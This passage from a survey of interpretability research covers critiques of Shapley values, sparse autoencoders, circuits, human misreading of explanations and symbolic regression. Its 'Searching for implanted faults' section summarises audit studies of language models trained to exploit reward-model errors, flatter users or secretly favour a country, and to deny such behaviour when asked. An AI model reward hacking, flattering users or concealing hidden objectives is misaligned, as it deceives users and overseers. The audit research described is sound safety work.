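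Other critics start from different definitions of what a score should mean. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, consider an input relevant if it helps to settle the prediction. They prove that for any number of yes-or-no inputs there are functions whose Shapley values give misleading information about which inputs are relevant. Such a conflict can arise if the fever-and-cough model is changed to give a score of 80 when the patient has either symptom. For a patient with a fever but no cough, the fever alone settles the score, yet the Shapley values are +30 for the fever and −10 for the absence of a cough. The −10 is correct as an average over the orders in which the inputs can be revealed, but a doctor could easily think that this patient's score would rise if a cough developed, when it would stay at 80.

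*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) claims that scoring each input separately fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. This would help with the original fever-and-cough model, where a score for the pair would include the points added only when both symptoms occur. Someone would still have to choose the groups or train a model to find them.

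### Plausible features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders avoid some of these problems because they describe a network's internal activity and don't have to divide up its output. But someone has to judge whether the features they find mean anything, and the usual method can give high scores even when the network has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random parameters. For each autoencoder, they took 100 features and had another language model, Llama 3.1, describe each one from passages that activated it. Llama then had to use the description to identify which words in other passages activated the feature. If it can do this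 well, researchers usually count the feature as interpretable.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Both were well above the scores for a control that replaced every word with fresh random noise, which performed close to chance. In the smallest models, however, random parameters lowered the scores noticeably.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the text. A random network still receives a distinct signal for each word and passes some version of it from layer to layer. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only for the word "Tuesday", and Llama can easily describe it. To test this, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained network, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed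 low in the random networks.

So the trained and random networks differed, but the standard score did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks. They also mention earlier work in which trained networks clearly did better than random ones, including a network trained on chess games.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, four leading types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation. Yet three found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. An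 autoencoder can therefore reproduce a network's activity fairly well using the wrong features.

They then trained autoencoders on the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3, keeping some components at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored close to normal ones for interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90), detecting known concepts (0.69 vs. 0.72) and editing specific facts (0.73 vs. 0.72).

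This is a serious criticism of the scores, but "random" somewhat overstates how little the restricted autoencoders could learn, and they may still have learned something useful. In one version, training could move each feature's direction until its cosine similarity with the starting direction fell to 0.8, so up to 36% of the direction's squared length could come from training. The component that determines when the feature is active could still learn freely.

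These results mean that a convincing label isn't enough to show that the features described earlier give a true picture of the model. The steering experiments on the "toxic persona" are stronger evidence than a label because they show that the direction affects behaviour, wherever it came from. But they don't show that the model itself treats the persona as a single unit.

### Several circuits for one network

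A circuit describes the steps of a computation, so it might seem less open to interpretation than a feature. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one circuit explains a network's behaviour. They trained networks on logical functions of yes-or-no inputs. These networks were small enough to list and check every candidate explanation, which nobody can do for a large language model.

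Many different explanations passed the researchers' tests. Several circuits within one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started with possible algorithms and looked for them in the network's activity, they found that more than one algorithm fitted, and that the same algorithm fitted in more than one place.

A simple function shows how an explanation can give a false picture of a model. Suppose the output should be "yes" if exactly one of two switches is on. A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same output for all four settings of the switches. If the network contains units for both methods, a researcher could find either circuit, confirm that it gives the right answers, and stop before finding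 the other.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the aim is only to predict and control the model. That seems only partly right, because an engineer who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know about both circuits. Removing one would leave the other working. The study used small networks trained on logical functions, which may have more or fewer competing explanations than a large network trained on text, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Researchers who find a circuit that works should look for others before they treat it as the only mechanism.

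### What people do with explanations

A correct explanation is useful only if people interpret it correctly. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested attribution methods on several kinds of faulty model. The methods could reveal that a classifier relied on the background of a picture, but they did not reliably identify training images with the wrong label. In an experiment, participants failed to use attribution maps to recognise defective models. They mainly looked at whether the models' predictions were right, which is misleading when a model relies on a shortcut.

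Two years later, the same lead researcher and others studied a harder and more realistic problem in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in image data and confirmed that the trained models relied on them. They then asked whether attributions, concept vectors or methods that find the most influential training examples would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not know what to look for. None was effective, and they did especially poorly on shortcuts with no obvious outline, such as a blurred background. Attributions also suggested that models relied on shortcuts when they did not.

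Explanations can still reveal an unsuspected shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag and the padding around aeroplanes without looking for either, but both occupied a definite part of the picture. Been Kim co-wrote both debugging studies, the randomisation tests and the impossibility theorem, so these criticisms are not completely independent.

Experienced professionals also misread explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used two tools, one that plots Shapley values and one that builds readable models like the pneumonia model. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. In Krishna and colleagues' summary of the result, data scientists could not use such tools effectively to debug models. They also cite an experiment in which a supposedly interpretable model made people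 worse at noticing its mistakes.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often saw explanation methods disagree. They then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used such methods in their work. In 68% of the responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When KernelSHAP was one of the two methods that disagreed, participants chose to rely on it about two-thirds of the time. In 86% of the responses about how they resolved disagreements, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

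The experiment had no correct answers, so it can't show how often the participants were wrong. But if people choose the explanation they already prefer, comparing several methods does not protect them from error. It might increase their confidence if they remember only the methods that agreed. A better rule would be to ask what each method measures, as in the 3x + y example, and then change the input and see which explanation predicts the result.

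### Searching for implanted faults

Those studies mostly gave people a finished explanation and asked for a judgement. Engineers looking for a fault can also question the model, form a suspicion and test it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied whether investigators can find an unknown fault this way.

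Researchers first taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model learned to do whatever it had been taught that reward models score highly, including things its training had never rewarded. Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model, and three discovered the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the model into revealing the objective, and searches of its training data.

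The three successful teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This suggests that access helped a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from looking inside the model. A team that can search the training data may find the documents from which the model learned its objective, with or without a sparse autoencoder. Measuring the autoencoder's contribution would have required several teams with the training data but no interpretability tools, and several with the tools but no training data. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of a tool from its users' skill.

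*AuditBench* (2026), a later project with some of the same researchers, solves part of this problem by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat the search many times with different tools. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. The models were also trained not to admit the behaviour when asked.

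Tools that examined the models' internal activity sometimes helped the investigator, but it did best with tools that used only the models' answers. The most effective of these had other language models write widely varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, yet did not help the investigator find more faults. Like the data scientists, the investigator had the information but did not use it well. Human experts might do better with the same tools, so the result doesn't prove that the tools are worthless.

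Implanted behaviours were also much easier to investigate in models that had learned them from invented documents than in models that had learned them from example conversations. A tool's success on implanted faults may therefore depend on how they were implanted, and a fault that arises by accident during ordinary training could be easier or harder to find than either kind.

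## Does a true account of an accurate model show how the world works?

People can correctly read a faithful explanation of an accurate model and still get the wrong idea of how the world works, because the model may reach the right answers by a different process from the one that produces the outcomes. Scientists need further reason to think that what is true of the model is also true of what it predicts.

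### Three faithful explanations that conflict

Imagine a bacterium that causes a rash and also releases a harmless enzyme into the blood. The enzyme is a near-perfect proxy, or stand-in, for the bacterium, since all but one patient in 10,000 have either both or neither. The rash appears in 70% of infected patients and 10% of everyone else. Let *B* be 1 if the bacterium is present and 0 if not, and let *E* be the same for the enzyme. Three models of the risk, in per cent, could then look like this:

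| Model | Predicted risk | Faithful explanation | Prediction for an infected patient without the enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium model | 10 + 60B | The bacterium adds 60 points | 70% |
| Enzyme model | 10 + 60E | The enzyme adds 60 points | 10% |
| Mixed model | 10 + 30B + 30E | Each adds 30 points | 40% |

The three models make the same prediction for any patient who has both or neither. A test set of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of containing no exceptions, in which case the models get identical scores. Each explanation is also faithful, since editing the enzyme value in a model's input affects the prediction as its explanation implies, but only the first explanation is right about the rash.

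To find out which one is right, doctors have to change something in patients. They could give infected patients a drug that blocks the enzyme but leaves the bacterium alone. If about 70 out of 100 still get the rash, the enzyme isn't causing it. An antibiotic would be useless here, because it would remove both the bacterium and the enzyme, and all three models predict a 10% risk for a patient with neither. Doctors can choose the right drug only if they already know that the bacterium makes the enzyme, which they can't learn from any of the models.

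In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. This example has far more than three such models, since 10 + 60(wB + (1 − w)E) makes the same predictions for nearly all patients whatever the value of *w*. A related term, underspecification, means that the data and the instruction to reduce error do not determine which of these models the training procedure returns. The result therefore depends on something else, such as the random starting values.

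Comparing explanations from many models helps to rule out a quirk of one training run, but an explanation they share can still be false. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, suggest that consistent explanations for patients with the same disease are more likely to reflect its cause, especially if several independent models agree. However, engineers often add a penalty on the squares of a model's parameters, and in the rash example this favours the mixed model, because 30² + 30² is half of 60². Every training run would then end up close to the mixed model, and all the explanations would wrongly attribute half of the extra risk to the enzyme.

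### Why better tests do not close the gap

Oh and Jin argue that this problem is general. A reliability test compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, and a faithfulness test compares the explanation with the model. Neither test compares the model's inner workings with the real process that leads from inputs to outcomes, and a claim about mechanism requires that comparison. They conclude that the two tests together can't justify such a claim, even if the model and the explanation pass perfectly.

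The easiest of the three cases is the COVID-19 detectors, where tests at new hospitals exposed their reliance on laterality markers. Even there, the saliency maps highlighted the markers in the same way as they highlighted cloudy patches in the lungs. Researchers could tell which was spurious only because they knew what radiologists look for and where the images had come from.

The earlier problem of a shortcut shared by two hospitals is harder if every hospital shares it. Suppose staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones at every hospital researchers can reach. (Oh and Jin suggest positioning as an example because its relationship with the diagnosis was consistent in both of the COVID-19 study's data sets.) A network that relies on positioning would then predict as well as one that relies on signs of disease, however many hospitals researchers add to the test.

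A patient who is sick but positioned like a healthy person would settle the question. Researchers could create an equivalent case by adding signs of disease to a healthy person's image without changing the posture, or they could look for a ward that positions everyone the same way. The first approach requires some prior knowledge of what the disease looks like, and the second requires some knowledge of how the ward works.

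In the last case, the model uses no shortcuts and its output matches reality for every possible input. It may still work differently inside, just as a quartz watch and a clockwork watch can always show the same time. A correct description of the quartz watch would not mention springs or gears. If a scientist's model happened to work as the world does, a faithful explanation of it would lead to a true belief about the world. Oh and Jin call this luck, because a colleague whose model worked differently would get the same test results and reach a false belief by the same reasoning.

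### What an accurate model can support

Some claims about the world follow from an accurate model. Training that minimises squared error pushes the output towards the average outcome among people with the same inputs. All three rash models correctly imply that about 70% of patients with the enzyme get the rash. The models' predictions differ only for patients who have the bacterium or the enzyme but not both, and the data contain almost no such patients. A faithful explanation can therefore support a claim about averages where data are plentiful, subject to sampling error. It can't show how much each input contributes separately, or what would happen if a doctor changed one of them.

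The philosopher Juan Durán defends a form of reliabilism, roughly the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. By that standard, a doctor can be justified in believing a prediction without knowing how the model arrived at it. Oh and Jin accept that reliability can justify believing a prediction, but not a claim about mechanism. The distinction seems right, since all three rash models are equally reliable and at most one can be right about the mechanism.

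For claims about mechanism, Oh and Jin use a distinction from another philosopher, Emily Sullivan. A how-possibly explanation names something that could cause the rash, while a how-actually explanation gives its real cause. Sullivan compares neural networks to the highly idealised models scientists already use, such as a frictionless slope, which can be informative even though they are false in many respects. On this view, scientists can get a possible explanation from a network even if it does not resemble what it models, provided they have a suitable link between the two, such as an established theory that connects facts about the model to facts about the world.

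Oh and Jin report a similar position from Carlos Zednik, who regards explanations of models as tools for exploration. This view also fits an older philosophical distinction between discovery, which is coming up with an idea, and justification, which is showing that it is right. In the work on knots, for example, attribution was used only for discovery.

Oh and Jin say that even a how-possibly claim needs outside support. A description of a model is only a description of an instrument until it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested by experiment. This condition isn't demanding, because scientists can find some way to test most clear claims about a disease. Vinuesa and colleagues are more hopeful that explanations can reveal real mechanisms, but they want researchers to combine explanations with causal reasoning, which would bring in the kind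 of outside information that Oh and Jin require.

The argument about luck seems too strict. A positive medical test can also be wrong, but doctors still treat it as a reason to suspect disease because they know how often it is right. If accurate models usually worked the same way as the things they predict, a faithful explanation would be a good, if fallible, reason to believe a claim about mechanism. This track record would itself be outside evidence, as Oh and Jin could reply, but researchers can collect it by training models on problems where they already know the mechanism.

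### Recovering Newton's law from the planets

Kepler, for example, described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force between every two bodies, F = G m₁m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the bodies' masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A model could predict the orbits using either approach.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, tried to recover the law from the motions of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They used a graph network, which treats each body as a node and each of the 465 pairs as a connection. For every pair, the network computes a vector Fᵢⱼ that represents the force on body *i* from body *j*. It then adds up the forces on each body and divides by a number mᵢ to get the acceleration:

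aᵢ = (Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ) / mᵢ, with Fⱼᵢ = −Fᵢⱼ

The division is Newton's second law, and the minus sign is Newton's third law, that forces between two bodies are equal and opposite. The researchers built in both. The network had to learn the rule for Fᵢⱼ and the masses, which the researchers did not supply. They trained it on 30 years of positions from NASA and kept the next three years for testing. (NASA calculates such tables by fitting equations of motion to observations, so they are much cleaner than raw measurements.)

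After training, the rule for the force was still spread over thousands of parameters. The researchers turned it into a formula with symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that reproduces a set of numbers. Vinuesa and colleagues describe genetic programming as well as the search through a library of terms mentioned earlier. Genetic programming builds formulas from simple operations, changes and combines them, and keeps the most successful. Lemos and colleagues used PySR, a genetic programming tool, on 500 examples of the network's forces. It tested over 100 million formulas made from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and favoured those that gained a lot of accuracy for little extra complexity.

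The best formula was

F⃗ = −G m₁m₂ r⃗ / r³

where r⃗ is the displacement between the bodies. Since r⃗ has length *r*, the strength of the force is G m₁m₂ / r², as in Newton's law. The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted off course after several months. When the researchers put the formula in place of the network's rule and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. Astronomers already knew the masses, so this was a real check on the result.

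The mass estimates were worst for bodies that have little effect on others, such as small moons. The force on a body is proportional to its mass, so its mass cancels out when the network calculates its acceleration. A wrong mass for a small moon therefore changes almost none of the predictions, and many models with the right law but different masses for that moon would fit the data about equally well.

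### Predicting orbits without the law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built much less physics into their model. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It took the planets' positions as a sequence and predicted the next position, much as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

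To test whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. They started with our solar system and supplied the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits. A network that already represented masses and distances should have needed only a few examples, but its predictions for the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of other solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a law that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression found the correct law in every sample.

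The strange formulas probably aren't rules that the transformer follows, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short one fits well. The more important finding is that the transformer's answers did not follow a single law. The test also measures how the network adapts to a new task, so it could have missed information about forces in the network's activity that fine-tuning failed to use.

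An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that a network may instead learn only enough about the board to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues took a network that could predict these moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The original training rewarded only the prediction of moves, so it didn't require the network to distinguish boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues relate their work to the Rashomon effect, since networks can produce the same outputs in different ways.

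### Why only one network found the force

The two orbital studies used different data and different tests, so comparing them can't isolate one cause, but the most important difference was probably how much physics the researchers built in. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had already noted that the parts of a graph network correspond to forces and the summing of forces. Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law only because of their assumptions, particularly the two laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every direction. Their network had to calculate accelerations from positions using something that behaved like a force, while the transformer could use any method that predicted the next position.

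*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated which missing assumptions mattered. One problem was how the transformer received positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and calculating gravity requires accurate distances. Liu and colleagues switched to ordinary coordinates in a simplified version of the task. They also added noise to the positions during training, which made the transformer better at recovering from its own small errors.

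These changes made the predictions more accurate, but the transformer still did not represent forces precisely. That depended on how many past positions it could see. The researchers trained probes to recover either the force or the dimensions of the ellipse from the transformer's activity, and measured their success by R², which is 1 for a perfect match:

| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) | Predictions |
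|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

When the transformer is given 100 past positions, it apparently fits an ellipse to them and continues along it, which is closer to Kepler's approach. When it is given only two, it apparently calculates a force, as Newton would. Faithful explanations of these two networks would be quite different, even though the networks are of the same type and were trained on the same kind of orbits. The one that resembles Newton's mechanism also predicts less accurately, so a researcher who chose the model with the best score would have picked the other.

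Although the probes alone can't show that the network uses this information, a transformer that sees only two positions has little alternative to calculating something like a force. If Δt is a short time step, the planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. Only the acceleration *a* is left to work out, and it is the force divided by the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues tried a window of two positions because they knew Newton's equation needs only two. Someone studying a system with unknown laws would not know which window to choose, and choosing by prediction error would lead them to the longer one.

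Oh and Jin reply to such successes that a faithful explanation may well describe the world if researchers allow the model to represent only mechanisms of the right form. But the choice of form is the researchers' own assumption about the world, and they need some other reason to believe it. The assumption also does not determine how the model carries out each step within that form.

This is a fair account of the transformer with two positions, but it understates what Lemos and colleagues achieved. They assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies, which ruled out other ways of predicting the motion. The network then learned from the data that the force weakens with the square of the distance and is proportional to both masses. Researchers who have good independent evidence for a general framework can therefore use a model to fill in some of the details.

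### A short equation is not yet a mechanism

Researchers who use symbolic regression often treat a short formula as one that people can understand. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) reviewed 16 earlier works on finding equations from data. All 16 linked interpretability to short formulas, but only two also linked it to a physical mechanism. A short formula can still explain nothing, as with cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) from the transformer study, which is at least as short as Newton's law.

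An accurate short formula can also lack a clear meaning. Rowan and Doostan imagine an experiment in which someone pushes the free end of a beam with force *F* and finds that it moves by

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

An engineer would recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam becoming stiffer as it bends. Suppose instead that *F* is the number of hours a student studies and *u* is the student's test result compared with the average. It's no longer clear what either term means. In both cases, the formula predicts that *u* starts to fall once *F* exceeds λ₁/(2λ₂). The engineer knows that pushing harder won't make the beam bend less, so this must be a flaw in the formula. For the student, it could be a flaw or a real effect of exhaustion, and the formula alone isn't enough to tell which.

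In another of their examples, an equation describes how a substance spreads through a moving fluid. Three of its terms represent known processes: transport by the flow, diffusion and reaction. A fourth term is just as simple, but nobody recognises it. Deleting it because it is unfamiliar would rule out a discovery, while keeping it gives scientists a better equation, though they don't yet know what process the term describes.

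Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned formula is interpretable only if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills a known gap in a theory derived from such principles. One such gap is how much energy a particular material stores when it stretches. By this definition, Kepler's laws were not interpretable when Kepler published them, because nobody knew why they held until Newton derived them decades later. They were still valuable, partly because they were simple enough to derive, and the derivation helped confirm Newton's theory. A neural network that predicted the same orbits would have been much harder to connect to a theory.

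Rowan and Doostan accept that, under their definition, a new basic principle can't be interpretable, because there is nothing deeper to derive it from. If a machine had produced the law of gravity before Newton, the formula would have failed their test. Derivation from known principles is therefore too narrow a standard for judging discoveries, although it works well for ordinary research within an established theory. A new principle can instead gain acceptance by correctly predicting things that played no part in its discovery, as Newton's law did when Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet.

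## Could the same gains be had without explaining the model?

An explanation deserves credit only for what people would not have found as easily without it. Collins's laboratory, for instance, discovered the antibiotic halicin with a neural network whose predictions nobody had explained. Scientists can also fit a readable model directly to their data, or ask an AI system for the finished result. To repair a classifier, engineers can use training methods that reduce its reliance on shortcuts without needing a heatmap.

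### Fitting a readable model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

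Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Three rules did about as well as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS needs over 130 answers, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

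An algorithm found those rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point. Suppose three rules misclassify 34% of cases and 20 rules misclassify 32%. Adding 0.01 per rule to the error gives totals of 0.37 and 0.52, so the algorithm chooses the shorter list.

The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The pneumonia records are better evidence, since a readable model slightly outperformed random forests on them. Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the most accurate models were short ones. The larger gains came from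 reading the models, correcting errors in the data and fitting the models again, so the repair argument also applies without a black box.

Rudin is more cautious about discovery, claiming only that a readable model "might also" find a hidden pattern that a black box can exploit. That depends on whether the researcher has supplied columns in which the pattern is simple. A table of patients has such columns, but a stretch of DNA or a photograph does not.

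Incomplete explanations are also less of a problem for discovery, because a scientist needs an idea to test rather than a replica of the model. In the planetary study, the extracted formula predicted orbits better than the network did, so it could replace the network, as Rudin would expect. But the network had first separated the motion of 31 bodies into forces between pairs, which made the search for a formula much easier.

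### A formula for dividing cells

In *Discovering interpretable models of scientific image data with deep learning*, Soelistyo and Lowe tried to get readable models from raw images. Their task was to distinguish dog kidney cells in metaphase, when the chromosomes line up before the cell divides, from cells in interphase, between divisions. The images showed chromatin, the cell's DNA and its packaging proteins.

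The researchers first trained an encoder on about 2.1 million unlabelled images. It compressed each image into 32 numbers, and the training favoured encodings in which each number captured a separate visual property. Four of the numbers described the size and elongation of the chromatin in the central cell. The researchers then compared four kinds of classifier, training ten of each.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Errors implied in about 800 test images | Size of the final formula |
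|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 99.7% | 2 | 9,697 |
| Encoder, then a dense network | 99.0% | 8 | 8,641 |
| Encoder, then a sparse network | 97.0% | 24 | 180 |
| Encoder, then a short formula | 97.4% | 21 | 17 |

The formulas keep about 98% of the accuracy of the dense networks, as Soelistyo and Lowe say, but they also make roughly nine times as many errors as the ordinary image network. The extra errors hardly matter to a biologist who wants to know what distinguishes the two stages, but they could matter a great deal in a diagnostic test.

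One of the best formulas classifies a cell as metaphase when

z₂₉ (z₁₇² + z₂₁²) − exp(exp(z₃)) ≥ 0

z₃ and z₂₉ describe size, and z₁₇ and z₂₁ describe elongation. If z₁₇ = z₂₁ = 1, z₂₉ = 2 and z₃ = −1, the result is about 4 − 1.4 = 2.6, which means metaphase. If z₃ is 1 instead, for a larger patch of chromatin, the result is about 4 − 15.2 = −11.2, which means interphase. A perfectly round patch is never classified as metaphase, because the first term is zero.

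The sparse networks also avoided a shortcut. Soelistyo and Lowe could reverse the dense networks' answers by changing only the neighbouring cells, probably because dividing cells push their neighbours away. All ten sparse networks used only the four numbers for the central cell, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from not using the shortcut.

Even this formula is easy to misread. Soelistyo and Lowe take it to show that metaphase cells are smaller, yet they explain the crowding effect by saying that dividing cells are larger. Both can be true if "size" in the formula means the area of the chromatin, which becomes compact before division. The formula is exact, but people had to name its variables by looking at images, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The method also moves part of the problem of explanation to the encoder, which is still a neural network. Biologists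 already knew how the two cell stages differ, so the study tests the method but adds no discovery.

### Finding hypotheses in text

Social scientists often want to know what distinguishes two sets of texts, such as headlines that attract many readers and those that attract few. They can show a language model samples of each, ask it for possible differences, and test its suggestions on other headlines. Or they can use a sparse autoencoder to list the features active in every headline, and look for features that correlate with a large readership. Someone then describes each of these features in words, such as "asks the reader a question", and the description becomes the hypothesis.

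*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) cites Movva and colleagues among those who have used sparse autoencoders in this way, and recommends testing every hypothesis the method generates. As with the many candidate measures for Alzheimer's, some will pass an ordinary 5% test by chance, so the tests need a stricter threshold. For an autoencoder with 10,000 features, dividing the 5% threshold by 10,000, to 0.0005%, keeps the chance of any false positives at about 5%.

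Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are best suited to finding unnamed concepts. This fits the earlier finding that simple probes work better when researchers already know which concept they want. But a language model that reads the headlines can also suggest unnamed concepts, so it is a more relevant comparison than a probe.

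A method that reads only a sample of headlines can miss rare differences. If a difference appears in only 1% of popular headlines, a sample of 50 of them has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. An autoencoder can process the whole archive, but it can find only differences for which it has a feature. A fair comparison would give both methods the same texts and computing budget, then count the hypotheses from each that hold up on new texts.

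In this work, the feature doesn't need to describe the language model accurately. If headlines phrased as questions attract more readers, researchers can confirm it by counting question marks. The autoencoder is used as a tool for analysing text, so its success here is weak evidence that it explains models correctly.

### When the machine supplies the proof

Mathematicians can now sometimes skip explanation methods. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

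About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that relying on a program to check proofs is less circular than it sounds, because the kernel applies fixed logical rules and programmers have written several versions in different languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. Mathematicians therefore don't have to trust the model or recover anything from its parameters.

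People may not fully understand the results they get this way. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports four machine checks of the whole proof, none of which found an error. But Alpöge does not understand all of the proof's arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

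Someone given such a proof learns that the statement is true and can build on it, which is enough for some purposes. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that AI helped the British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy settle a conjecture after 40 years of work, and that he would otherwise probably have died without knowing the answer. The same report says that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, though Kim does not know whether anyone understands that proof.

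In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners argue that solving problems is only a proxy for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people needed the insight to find it. That no longer holds when a machine finds the proof. With the knot theorem, by contrast, the mathematicians could explain why heavy twisting broke their first conjecture and which quantity repaired it.

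But people can study a proof without studying the network that produced it. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide is unfinished and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not itself prove. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician Phillip Engel wrote a note streamlining and clarifying the arguments in an earlier, badly written proof by Alpöge and Claude. So people may come to understand such proofs later, if enough of them are willing to do the work.

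A written account of a proof can be unfaithful too. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, with the Lean version and found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. A reader who studied the paper to learn why the checked proof works could have studied the wrong argument.

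András Juhász, one of the mathematicians behind the knot theorem, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. By that standard, explaining a fitted network is one option among several, and in pure mathematics it is no longer the obvious first choice. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so if an AI system proposes a cause for a disease, someone still has to test it by experiment.

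### Repairing a classifier without an explanation

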